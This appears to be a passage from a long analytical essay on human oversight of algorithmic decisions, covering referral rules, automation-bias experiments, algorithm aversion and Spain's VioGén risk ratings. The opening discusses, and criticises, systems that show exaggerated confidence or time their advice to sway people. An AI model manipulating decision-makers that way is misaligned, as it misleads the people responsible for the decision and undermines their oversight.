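The objection to displaying exaggerated confidence is that it misleads the person who is supposed to decide. A doctor who sees 95% when the true figure is 80% may skip a test she would otherwise have ordered. She may also have information that the model lacks, and she can't weigh it properly against a false number. One could reply that people misinterpret accurate numbers too, so the best number to show is the one that leads to the best decisions. But the method probably works only if people don't know about it. Once doctors learn that the display exaggerates, they are likely to discount it,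 even when a high figure is accurate.

A program can influence people without falsifying anything by choosing when to show them advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) had 1,096 people online estimate the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release. In the main version, each participant first made an estimate, and a program then showed the algorithm's estimate only if it was likely to be more accurate. These participants scored 0.781 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.770 for those who always saw the algorithm's estimate after making their own and 0.719 for those who never saw it.

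The improvement over constant advice is small, and the algorithm alone did better on this scale, at about 0.80. But all the estimates that participants saw were genuine. Noti and Chen kept the program that estimates risk separate from the one that decides when to give advice, so that nobody would train the risk program to sway people with biased estimates.

The timing of an AI's recommendation can also influence people's decisions. In *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging*, Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues (2023) suggest showing the recommendation immediately when the AI is very confident and has a better record than the person, because people tend to stick with the first answer they see. Otherwise, the person would decide first. This is more honest than showing a false number, but it still works by discouraging people from thinking for themselves.

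### What can go wrong

Confidence figures are least reliable on unfamiliar cases, which are often the ones that most need a referral. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not the best rule when the model's probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. This should help if the errors follow a stable pattern, but not if a hospital buys a new scanner and the model becomes right in only 80% of the cases where it reports 95% confidence. With the costs used earlier, keeping each of those cases costs 20 on average, while referring it would cost 7.

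Supporters can reply that the referral rule could include a second check, which would refer images that differ too much from the training data, however confident the model is. CoDoC also protects against a model that is always overconfident, because it measures accuracy at each confidence score. But those measurements come from past cases, so a hospital would have to repeat them after any major change.

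The person's confidence can be unreliable too, because it tends to move towards the AI's. Li and colleagues had 270 people predict other people's incomes in three rounds of 40 tasks, first alone, then with an AI, and then alone again. During the second round, participants' confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's, and the effect persisted in the third round. This makes a rule that picks the more confident party less useful, because the two confidence levels become similar even if one party is much more accurate.

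Recording the person's answer and confidence before she sees the AI's answer solves part of this problem. It may not be enough for someone who works with the AI every day, since the effect lasted after the AI was gone. Li and colleagues found that the effect was weaker when participants learned immediately whether they were right, but police and courts can rarely provide such feedback. A better solution is to ignore how confident people say they are and rely on how often they have been right in similar cases, as CoDoC and learning to defer both do.

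Referral can also affect some social groups more than others. Mozannar and Sontag tested a system for detecting hate speech and offensive language in tweets, and measured the gap in wrongful flags between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert. It rose to 0.449 when each tweet went to whichever of the two had the higher estimated confidence.

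Adding a fair expert can make a system less fair. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30 of 100 harmless tweets from one group and 10 of 100 from another. Its mistakes in the second group have low confidence scores, so those tweets go to an expert, who corrects 9 of the 10. The 30 mistakes in the first group remain because the model made them with high confidence. The gap between the groups' error rates grows from 20 percentage points to 29, although nobody is worse off.

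Handing uncertain cases to a person can also leave people worse off. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) discusses loan applicants from groups that are under-represented in a lender's data. The model's predictions for them are more often uncertain, so they wait longer for a decision and depend more on which loan officer they get. When the question is whether someone will commit another crime, the person who takes over can't foresee the answer any better than the model can.

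Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the human decision-maker every prediction and flag the uncertain ones in yellow, although they are unsure whether this improves decisions. Madras and colleagues would keep referral but train the system with a penalty for unequal error rates. In their simulations, the most accurate systems that had learned to defer also had the highest accuracy for their worst-served group. With either approach, an organisation has to measure each group's errors across the whole system, because testing the model and the reviewers separately would not have revealed the gap of 0.449.

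Finally, if the rule works, the reviewers see only hard cases, which is one of Bainbridge's ironies. Knowing that the model was unsure about every case they receive could also make them too suspicious. Their error rate could therefore rise after the system is introduced, and the threshold would then be too high. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies referral rules that keep learning as the experts change. Such rules could help if the reviewers' errors are discovered quickly.

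A simpler remedy, proposed by Mazzoni and colleagues, is to send the reviewer a random selection of the cases in which the model is confident. This keeps her in practice and is the only way to discover errors among cases that the model would otherwise decide alone. Suppose a hospital checks 500 confident cases. If the confidence figures imply a 1% error rate, the reviewer should find about five errors. If she finds 40, the figures are wrong, and the hospital should stop relying on the rule until it has measured them again. The checks work only if she doesn't know which cases the model was confident about, because otherwise she may approve them without looking.

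## Do people notice when automated advice is wrong?

Spot checks and human overrides of a model only work if the person can recognise a wrong answer. Since the 1990s psychologists have tested this by deliberately giving people wrong advice. Estimates of how often it misleads them range from about 2% to about 80%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers count.

### What to count

Counting how often people agree with the system is the simplest method, but it can't reveal automation bias, because two accurate raters agree most of the time without influencing each other. Suppose an officer and a model each rate women's risk as high or low, each is right in 90% of cases, and their mistakes are independent. They will give the same rating 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), even if the officer never sees the model's rating.

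Some researchers measure automation bias only by how often people agree with wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with doctors training in breast imaging, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. That count can include mistakes the doctors would have made without the AI. For example, if they matched 30 of 100 wrong suggestions but would have given 20 of those answers anyway, the AI misled them 10 times.

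Even the strict method, which counts only switches from right to wrong, can produce very different figures depending on which decisions are included in the total. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. The doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of those 48, which is 35% of them but 2% of all decisions. The 35% describes how well doctors resist bad advice, while the 2% also depends on how often they get it.

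Experiments that show doctors the AI's answer right after they give their own probably understate the problem in clinics where the AI's answer appears first, because a doctor who has just answered has already thought about the case and may want to defend her view. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, two weeks passed between the unaided answer and the assisted one. With that gap, participants are not defending an answer they have just given, but people also change their minds over two weeks for no particular reason, so some of the changes attributed to the AI would have happened without it.

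Giving up a right answer for a model's wrong one doesn't necessarily mean that someone reasoned badly. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and a model is right 95% of the time, with two possible answers and independent mistakes. They disagree with the model right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of all cases, and with the doctor right in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. If she can't tell these cases apart, she should switch every time they disagree, which cuts her error rate from 20% to 5%. On the strict test, she would still have abandoned every right answer the model contradicted.

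*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes Kathleen Mosier and colleagues' original definition of automation bias, which is about failing to check other evidence, not about switching answers. To show automation bias in this sense, an experiment has to give people other evidence they could check and find that they ignored it or never looked at it.

### Planted errors and rare ones

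Most experiments contain far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) put errors into three of six cases. By contrast, in the randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model's displayed answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%.

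People who see an error every few minutes, as they may in a laboratory study, have reason to stay alert. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes *automation complacency*, in which people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Laboratory results may therefore understate how often people accept any given error but overstate the total harm. If half of all advice is wrong and people follow 20% of the wrong advice, they follow wrong advice in 10 of every 100 decisions. If 2% is wrong and they follow half of that, they do so in 1 of every 100.

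Researchers plant errors because studying rare ones takes many readings. Suppose that pathologists would have been right unaided in 100 of the 120 readings where the model was wrong, and that they changed to a wrong answer in 20 of those 100 after seeing its advice. The estimated share of correct answers lost to wrong advice would be 20%, give or take about 8 percentage points, after more than 5,000 readings.

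The cases can also be unusual. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied how radiologists respond to AI support, using a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. In the English screening records used to test CoDoC, fewer than 2 in 100 did. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the cases will search differently from one who expects it rarely.

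### False alarms in the cockpit

Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues published the founding study with professionals in 1998. Twenty-five airline pilots flew a simulator with computerised displays and missed more than half of the automation failures, which happened without warning. The computer also displayed a false engine fire message while the ordinary engine instruments showed nothing wrong. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down, although they had said in interviews that such a message alone wouldn't convince them of a fire. About two-thirds later remembered at least one confirming sign that had never appeared.

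The shutdowns are easier to excuse than the false memories. An airliner can land on its other engine, and a real fire may destroy the plane, so a pilot could reasonably act on weak evidence. The false memories suggest that some pilots assumed the instruments agreed with the computer. They also mean that a pilot's report of having checked isn't good evidence that she did.

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) included a comparison group without a computer, which the pilot study lacked. They gave 80 students a simulated flight task that involved watching gauges. Half had a computer that also monitored the gauges and told them when to act. The researchers told the students that the gauges were completely reliable and that the computer wasn't. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When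 the computer gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

The omission errors are good evidence of automation bias in the original sense, because both groups had the same events and gauges and only one had the computer. The students without it had to look at the gauges, and many of those with it evidently stopped looking. But the participants were students with nothing at stake, and the computer failed more often than aircraft equipment does.

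According to *Check the box!*, a later simulator study found two-pilot crews just as prone to automation bias as pilots flying alone. Evidence on whether accountability helps is mixed. *Check the box!* cites a simulator study in which making people responsible for their accuracy or overall performance reduced the bias. In the 1998 study, the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, though pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors.

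### Wrong advice to doctors

Medicine has since produced most of the evidence. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice overturned correct judgements at rates of 6% to 11%. *Stuck on Suggestions* also cites a pooled estimate that faulty decision support makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. The increase is relative, so a doctor who would misjudge 20 of 100 such cases without the advice would misjudge about 25 with it.

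These mistakes also happen outside laboratories. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which a computer misread patients' heart tracings as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of these cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. Nobody recorded what the clinicians would have concluded alone, so the strict measure can't be applied here.

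The most alarming figures come from a 2023 mammography study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that were presented as an AI's but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that the radiologists' accuracy was roughly 80% when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

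The experiment had no readings without a suggestion, so this gap of up to 60 percentage points doesn't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. If the inexperienced readers would have scored 60% alone, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. If they would have scored 40%, right suggestions added 40 points and wrong ones took away 20. Even so, very experienced radiologists seem very unlikely to have misread more than half of these images when working alone, so some probably deferred to a suggestion they would otherwise have rejected.

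*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on the same 20 brain scans, with and without AI that looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries). On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when working alone and 23% when using the AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. With so few readers at each level, one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could account for much of the difference.

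The 28 pathology specialists in *Stuck on Suggestions* estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for a type of genetic test. In 560 assisted estimates, the specialists crossed the threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. They went from right to wrong in 38 of those cases, about 7% of all assisted estimates, which is the paper's rate of automation bias. They went from wrong to right in the other 29, so by this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although on average it brought their estimates closer to the truth. The average is probably the better guide to whether the AI helped, because the threshold measure could count a specialist as misled for moving from 24% to 26% but not for moving from 30% to 70%.

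Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong advice still misleads doctors who have been trained to use language models. All 44 participants practised in Pakistan and had taken a 20-hour course on the models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group was offered recommendations without errors, and the other was offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's summary service. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the other, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower.

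The training didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. The trial also compared bad advice with good advice rather than no advice, so even doctors who ignored every wrong recommendation would have scored lower than the control group because they had less help. *Augmentation or erosion*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes more generally that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies and doesn't establish how large the effects are.

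Chanda and colleagues studied what makes a wrong answer convincing by having each doctor rate whether the model's sources supported its answer. When the model was wrong and a doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source backed the model. These doctors had looked at the evidence the model chose, and it misled them.

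The numbers are small, and a doctor who already finds an answer persuasive may judge its sources more favorably. But relying on sources was sensible overall. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought a source supported the model's answer, the model was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. The assisted doctors' overall accuracy also rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Relying on sources led them to abandon 17 right answers, but it also helped them correct 110 wrong ones.

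### Annotators and cadets

Experiments with larger samples mostly use simpler tasks. In a study by Beck and colleagues, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people in the United States checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants handled only about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly, even though the table with the correct figure was on the same screen.

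Before the task, some participants had completed a survey of their attitudes to AI. Those who liked AI and automation missed more errors, and the sceptics were more accurate. Beck and colleagues rank attitude as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics. But the design favoured sceptics. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so someone who rejected them all would have been right 57% of the time, and someone who accepted them all 43%. The sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, which could easily have made them the less accurate group in a task where only 2% of suggestions were wrong.

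In *What is Human in Judgment?*, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. The paper reports that cadets switched to follow the AI's wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the other group. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, from which the paper infers that aversion to advice was a more common problem than overreliance on it.

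The 45% probably doesn't measure aversion. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But each participant had five of the easier rounds used for this analysis, and an AI gave the advice in about four-ninths of all rounds, so the cadets would have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The paper reports 516, so it seems to include nearly every such round, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet. The advice would have been right in about 258 of them. If the cadets "rejected" it in 229, most had probably given the right answer already and had nothing to change.

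The same correction roughly doubles the rates of automation bias, because only about half the rounds contained wrong advice. In those rounds the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, which matches the paper's own adjusted estimates. The cadets still did better, which the paper cautiously attributes to their training, but knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The two surveys also took place three years apart. And the public had more reason to take advice, because in the practice rounds they identified only 52% of aircraft correctly, little better than guessing between two answers, compared with 77% for the cadets.

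### When people reject good advice

Rejecting correct automated advice can also be fatal. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

In the 2015 paper that named algorithm aversion, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do in their course. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts and results before choosing were less likely to pick it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human. They apparently forgave their own errors more easily than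 the model's.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in 2019 and called it *algorithm appreciation*. They asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and asked again. The advice was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The usual measure in such experiments is the *weight of advice*:

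weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 20, is advised 40 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that people in Logg and colleagues' work gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of about 0.45, while people typically give advice from others a weight of only about 0.3. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary people did, and their accuracy suffered.

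The two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had watched the algorithm make mistakes and those in the other experiments had not. The decisions also differed, and it is easier to move part of the way towards an algorithm's estimate than to stake one's pay on it entirely. On this reading, aversion should be most common where people soon learn the results, as in weather forecasting. Police officers and judges often never learn whether a rating was wrong, so they have less reason to lose faith in the ratings.

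In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted some incorrect outputs and distrusted some correct ones. The study measured their trust but not whether they changed any decisions.

### Why people miss errors

Researchers have offered at least four explanations for why people follow wrong advice. People may be saving effort, or they may have too many other things to watch. The advice may act as an *anchor*, a starting point from which people don't move far enough. Or they may be reasonably trusting a source that is usually right. The predictions are surprisingly similar:

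| Explanation | Experts | Time pressure | Difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved effort | Accept fewer errors, because checking costs them less | Makes checking costlier, so people accept more errors | More errors accepted where checking is laborious |
| Divided attention | Accept fewer errors if routine work needs less of their attention | More errors if people must do several things at once | Difficulty of the other tasks matters most |
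| Anchoring | Move less, because they have firmer views | Less time to move away from the advice | Stronger pull when people are unsure |
| Reasonable trust | Follow less, because their own answers are better | Follow more, because hurried answers are worse | Follow more where the system is better than they are |

So although several of these studies show that novices defer more than experts, that finding provides little evidence of why. Experiments that change how much time or effort checking takes, or what people know about the system's reliability, are more useful.

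Beck and colleagues asked some participants only to mark a suggestion as wrong, and others to enter the right figure as well. The second group made fewer corrections, as we would expect if effort discourages people from correcting errors. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Participants also spent about 55 seconds on both wrong and right suggestions, which suggests they weren't clicking through without reading. Laziness therefore seems to explain at most a small part of these errors.

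Divided attention could explain the results from the flight simulators, where people had several things to do at once. It can't be the whole explanation, because the doctors in most of these experiments had a single case and nothing else to monitor.

The case for anchoring rests mainly on the pathology experiment. The specialists' final estimates gave almost as much weight to the AI (0.44) as to their own earlier view (0.55). But this doesn't have to be a bias. For two independent estimates with no systematic error, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

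*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²)

where *s* is the typical size of the person's errors and *a* that of the adviser's. If they are equally good, the right weight is 0.5. If the AI's errors are half as large, it is 0.8, and a specialist who gives it 0.44 is relying on it too little. Better evidence of anchoring is that the AI's poor estimates also pulled the specialists towards them, though less strongly than its good ones.

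People whose trust is reasonable should respond to information about reliability. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that their adviser had been extensively tested, but the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Neither group cared much whether the adviser was an AI or a human, which suggests that some of what researchers call automation bias is how people take advice in general. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Participants who adjusted their trust thoughtfully should have become more suspicious after three errors, provided they noticed them.

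Many participants probably missed errors because they didn't understand the material, a simpler explanation that the other four tend to obscure. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Trying harder doesn't help people notice errors in something they don't understand. *Augmentation or erosion* cites research in which gaps in knowledge contributed about as much to failed diagnoses as biases did.

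This may also explain some of the conflicting results on expertise. The most experienced aneurysm readers could apparently see for themselves that a marked feature was harmless. Radiologists categorise mammograms partly by judgement, so even an expert has no decisive fact to rule out a wrong suggestion. In the pathology experiment, where judging by eye is notoriously unreliable, the model's estimates imply that specialists with over 15 years' experience relied on the AI only 0.18 less, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those with under five years' experience.

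Results on time pressure conflict more directly. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one experiment in which hurried people relied on automation more and another in which they relied on it less. The specialists in its own experiment gave the AI somewhat more weight when they had only ten seconds for an image, yet harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280. After those switches, estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. A countdown may also be a poor imitation of a busy hospital, where doctors are short of time because many patients are waiting and can choose which cases to hurry.

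## Do people improve risk ratings when they override them?

Checking whether a police officer was right to change a risk rating requires following what happened afterwards, which the officer's decision may have affected. Laboratory studies avoid this problem because the researchers plant the errors and so know which advice is wrong. Economists and statisticians have found partial solutions for studying the decisions of judges, child-protection workers and hiring managers. The figures on Spain's VioGén mostly measure how often officers override it rather than whether they are right to.

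### How VioGén produces a rating

The Spanish interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007, everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The form that police used from 2019 has 35 risk indicators, covering the history of violence, the man, the woman's vulnerability, any children and aggravating circumstances. The 58 answers mentioned earlier come from records of an older version. Martínez Garay (2025) explains in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that officers should let the woman tell her story, ask open questions and work out the answers themselves, rather than read the form's questions aloud.

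Police officers use their judgement before the software calculates anything. If a woman agrees to sex without protest because her earlier refusals led to screaming and insults, one officer might record this as forced sex and another might not. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that nearly every indicator requires this kind of judgement.

The software then adds up the weighted answers. The current weights are secret, but *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) gives the cut-offs of an earlier version. Eticas, which audits algorithms, did the audit without access to the system's data.

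| Level | Points (earlier version) | Share of active cases in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Not appreciated | up to 9.4 | 45.3% |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | 41.8% |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | 12.0% |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | 0.8% |
| Extreme | over 45.3 | 0.02% |

Specific police protection begins at a medium rating, so about 13% of active cases qualified for it. The designers chose the cut-offs partly to keep each group in proportion to the resources available. A smaller budget doesn't change anyone's rating until someone moves the cut-offs, so Eticas goes too far in concluding that funding cuts directly reduce a woman's chance of protection. But a "low" rating partly reflects the resources available to police, and an officer who raises it may disagree with where the budget put the cut-off rather than with the prediction.

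Since 2019 the software has also calculated a separate risk of homicide from 13 of the indicators. If that risk is high, the software automatically raises a rating from one of the bottom two levels to medium or high. The developers report that the homicide scale flags 84% of women who are later killed and wrongly flags 40% of the others. About 0.03% of the women in VioGén have been killed. At those rates, for every 10,000 women, the scale would flag two or three of the three who will be killed and about 4,000 others. An officer seems unlikely to do much better from one interview.

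She can still try, because VioGén lets her raise the rating, but not lower it, if she has evidence that the form doesn't capture.

Letting officers raise risk ratings but not lower them can be worthwhile even when most of their changes are wrong. Martínez Garay describes a 2016 study of 407 cases, in which VioGén rated 211 women's risk as "not appreciated". Three of them reported another attack within three months. Suppose officers had raised ten of the 211 ratings, including one of those three. Nine of the changes would have been unnecessary, but the ten together would still have done more good than harm if leaving a woman in danger is more than nine times as bad as protecting one who is safe. The officers would also have done better than chance, since ten ratings picked at random would include at least one of the three women only about 14% of the time.

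### What 95% acceptance can mean

Officers reportedly leave the automatic rating unchanged in 95% of cases, a figure Eticas takes from a 2014 thesis by Zurita Bayona. Officials gave the *New York Times* the same figure for an investigation that The Star republished in 2024. Either the rate at which officers override the rating has stayed remarkably stable through several revisions of the form, or people are repeating an old number.

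Eticas infers that officers are delegating their judgement to the system, and considers the system automated in practice. The acceptance rate alone can't support this inference. Suppose the system rates 50 of 1,000 women too low. An officer who reads every file carefully and raises exactly those 50 ratings accepts 95% of the ratings. An officer who raises every twentieth rating without opening a file also accepts 95%, but she will correct only about two or three of the 50 errors.

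The one-way rule makes the figure even harder to interpret. If an officer thinks 50 of the 1,000 ratings are too low and 150 are too high, she can override only the 50. The records will show 95% acceptance, though she disagrees with one rating in five. She can also change the answers on the form before the rating becomes final, which doesn't count as an override.

The override rate limits how much officers can help. If they raise 5% of ratings, they can correct at most 5% of all ratings.

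Other evidence suggests that many officers don't check the ratings carefully. Eticas cites a 2020 report that officers relied more on the automatic rating when the pandemic increased their workload. Eticas also reports that only 2,000 of the 27,000 officers who monitor VioGén cases specialise in this kind of violence. A police union told the *Times* that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. An officer with that many cases is unlikely to look for evidence against each low rating.

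At a large station where women see whichever officer is on duty, the police could test whether overrides help by comparing officers who raise ratings often with officers who do so much less. The women who see each group should be similar, so fewer repeat attacks among those who saw the first group would suggest that the extra overrides protect people. The comparison would fail if women chose their officer, and Eticas interviewed one who did. She waited at the station from 4pm to 4am for a new shift because the first officer had called her a liar.

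### Women killed after a low rating

The *Times* examined a Spanish judicial agency's reports, which gave the ratings of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. The interior ministry replied that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was not the partner the police had assessed. The ministry would not release the ratings of all 247 women who had been assessed and later killed since 2007.

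The ratings may still be useful despite this count. The bottom two levels contained 83% of active cases in 2024 but only 56% of these 98 killings, so a woman with a higher rating was about four times as likely to be killed as one with a lower rating. This estimate is rough because the killings took place over a longer period than the case figures cover. The real difference in danger may be larger, because women with higher ratings had more protection. Most of the women killed were in the bottom levels because most women in the system are there. Martínez Garay also urges caution in judging VioGén by homicides, because they are so rare that any system will miss some and raise many false alarms.

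In some cases, though, officers could have gathered more of the evidence they would need to override a rating. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid reported her husband for beating her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. According to the police report, she was tired during the interview and wanted to go home. Her neighbours told the *Times* that the police had not interviewed them, nor had they interviewed the staff at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble.

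Eticas counted 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 after reporting violence, and classed 71 as cases VioGén had missed. This is much weaker evidence than the *Times* count, because Eticas didn't have the women's ratings. It instead classed a case as missed if the woman had no protection order, which is a judge's decision. For the same reason, Eticas can't establish its claim that VioGén gives lower ratings to women without children. It based that claim on protection orders, which 6 of 21 childless women had, compared with 48 of 100 mothers.

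In eldiario.es' *Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence* (2022), ministry sources dismiss the audit because it interviewed only 31 women, while police had made more than five million assessments. They add that the rating merely supports an expert officer's judgement. The first objection is fair if anyone generalises from the interviews, which Eticas itself warns against, but the ministry had refused Eticas access to the data that would have allowed a larger study. The second objection holds only if officers exercise that judgement, which Eticas doubts.

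### A rating that reportedly went down

In September 2020 Spain's National Court held the interior ministry liable for failing to protect a woman whose husband had killed her about a month after she reported him. Del Pozo Pérez (2023), in *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género*, writes that the algorithm had rated her risk as low and the officers then recorded it as "not appreciated" without further inquiries. The judge who refused her a protection order cited that rating.

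If so, the officers did what the one-way rule forbids. The *Times* describes what appears to be the same case, the 2016 killing of Stefany González Escarraman, but reports that VioGén itself produced the "negligible" rating.

Del Pozo Pérez's article may explain the difference. According to her account of the judgment, the officers left important facts off the form. The husband had a record of violence against women, the attack took place in front of the children, and the woman said that he had also been sexually violent. Leaving out facts like these lowers the automatic score, so officers could have moved the rating from "low" to "not appreciated" by completing the form again, without an override. This explanation would fit both accounts, but neither confirms it. The police may also not yet have enforced the rule strictly in 2016.

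On any of these readings, a ban on lowering the final rating offers little protection if officers can lower the score through the answers. The judge was supposed to be a second check, but she relied on the same rating and believed that the husband had no criminal record.

### What changed in 2025

The ministry announced a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025. The main change, reported in The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), is that the software can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk. The full rules are in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025.

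The rules remove the "not appreciated" level because some women with that rating had later suffered serious attacks. The lowest rating is now "low". The police must reassess a woman with this rating within 60 days if a court has imposed measures on the man, and within 90 days if it hasn't. For women in the 90-day group, the change may be mostly in the rating's name.

Officers must now tell each woman her risk level and the most important indicators in her case. Among the women Eticas interviewed, 35% had never learned their rating. In complex cases, the police must also keep checking on the woman for a period before closing her file. The ministry states that the system does not learn from new data and that its cut-offs do not change automatically, so the hybrid with a learned model is still only a proposal.

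According to the rules, the officer makes the final decision whether or not she agrees with the system, but she can still override a risk rating only to raise it.

Officers can complete the form as often as necessary for up to 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the file for the court. This should improve the ratings, since officers have time to find witnesses and replace "don't know" with an answer. But it also lets officers lower a rating by redoing the form, as they may have done in the 2016 case. A judge who sees only the final version can't tell whether an earlier one gave a higher rating. The simplest remedy would be to show her every version, with the reason for each change.

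### Acceptance in Catalonia and Poland

Staff accept the results of some other systems even more often. The Catalan prison service uses RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and the estimate can affect whether he gets parole. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with RisCanvi in 3.2% of cases. In Poland, advisers changed the group an algorithm had chosen for a job-seeker in only 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz.

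The Polish figure is so low that, if the algorithm put even 5% of people in the wrong group, advisers left at least 4.4% of all people there. Together with the heavy workloads and the managers who discouraged changes, this is good evidence of rubber-stamping.

The RisCanvi figure is harder to judge, but it is worrying because of the direction of the errors. Martínez Garay finds that the system is fairly good at identifying prisoners who are unlikely to commit another violent crime, but much worse at identifying those who will. Many high ratings are false alarms, yet prosecutors give them great weight. Staff could do the most good by lowering high ratings that are wrong, which a rule like Spain's would prevent. If prisons allowed overrides in only one direction, they might need to let staff lower ratings but not raise them.

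### Bail in Kentucky

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail. For defendants rated low or moderate risk, the law made release without a payment the default, but judges could override this if they gave a reason. Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and even this increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes also increased.

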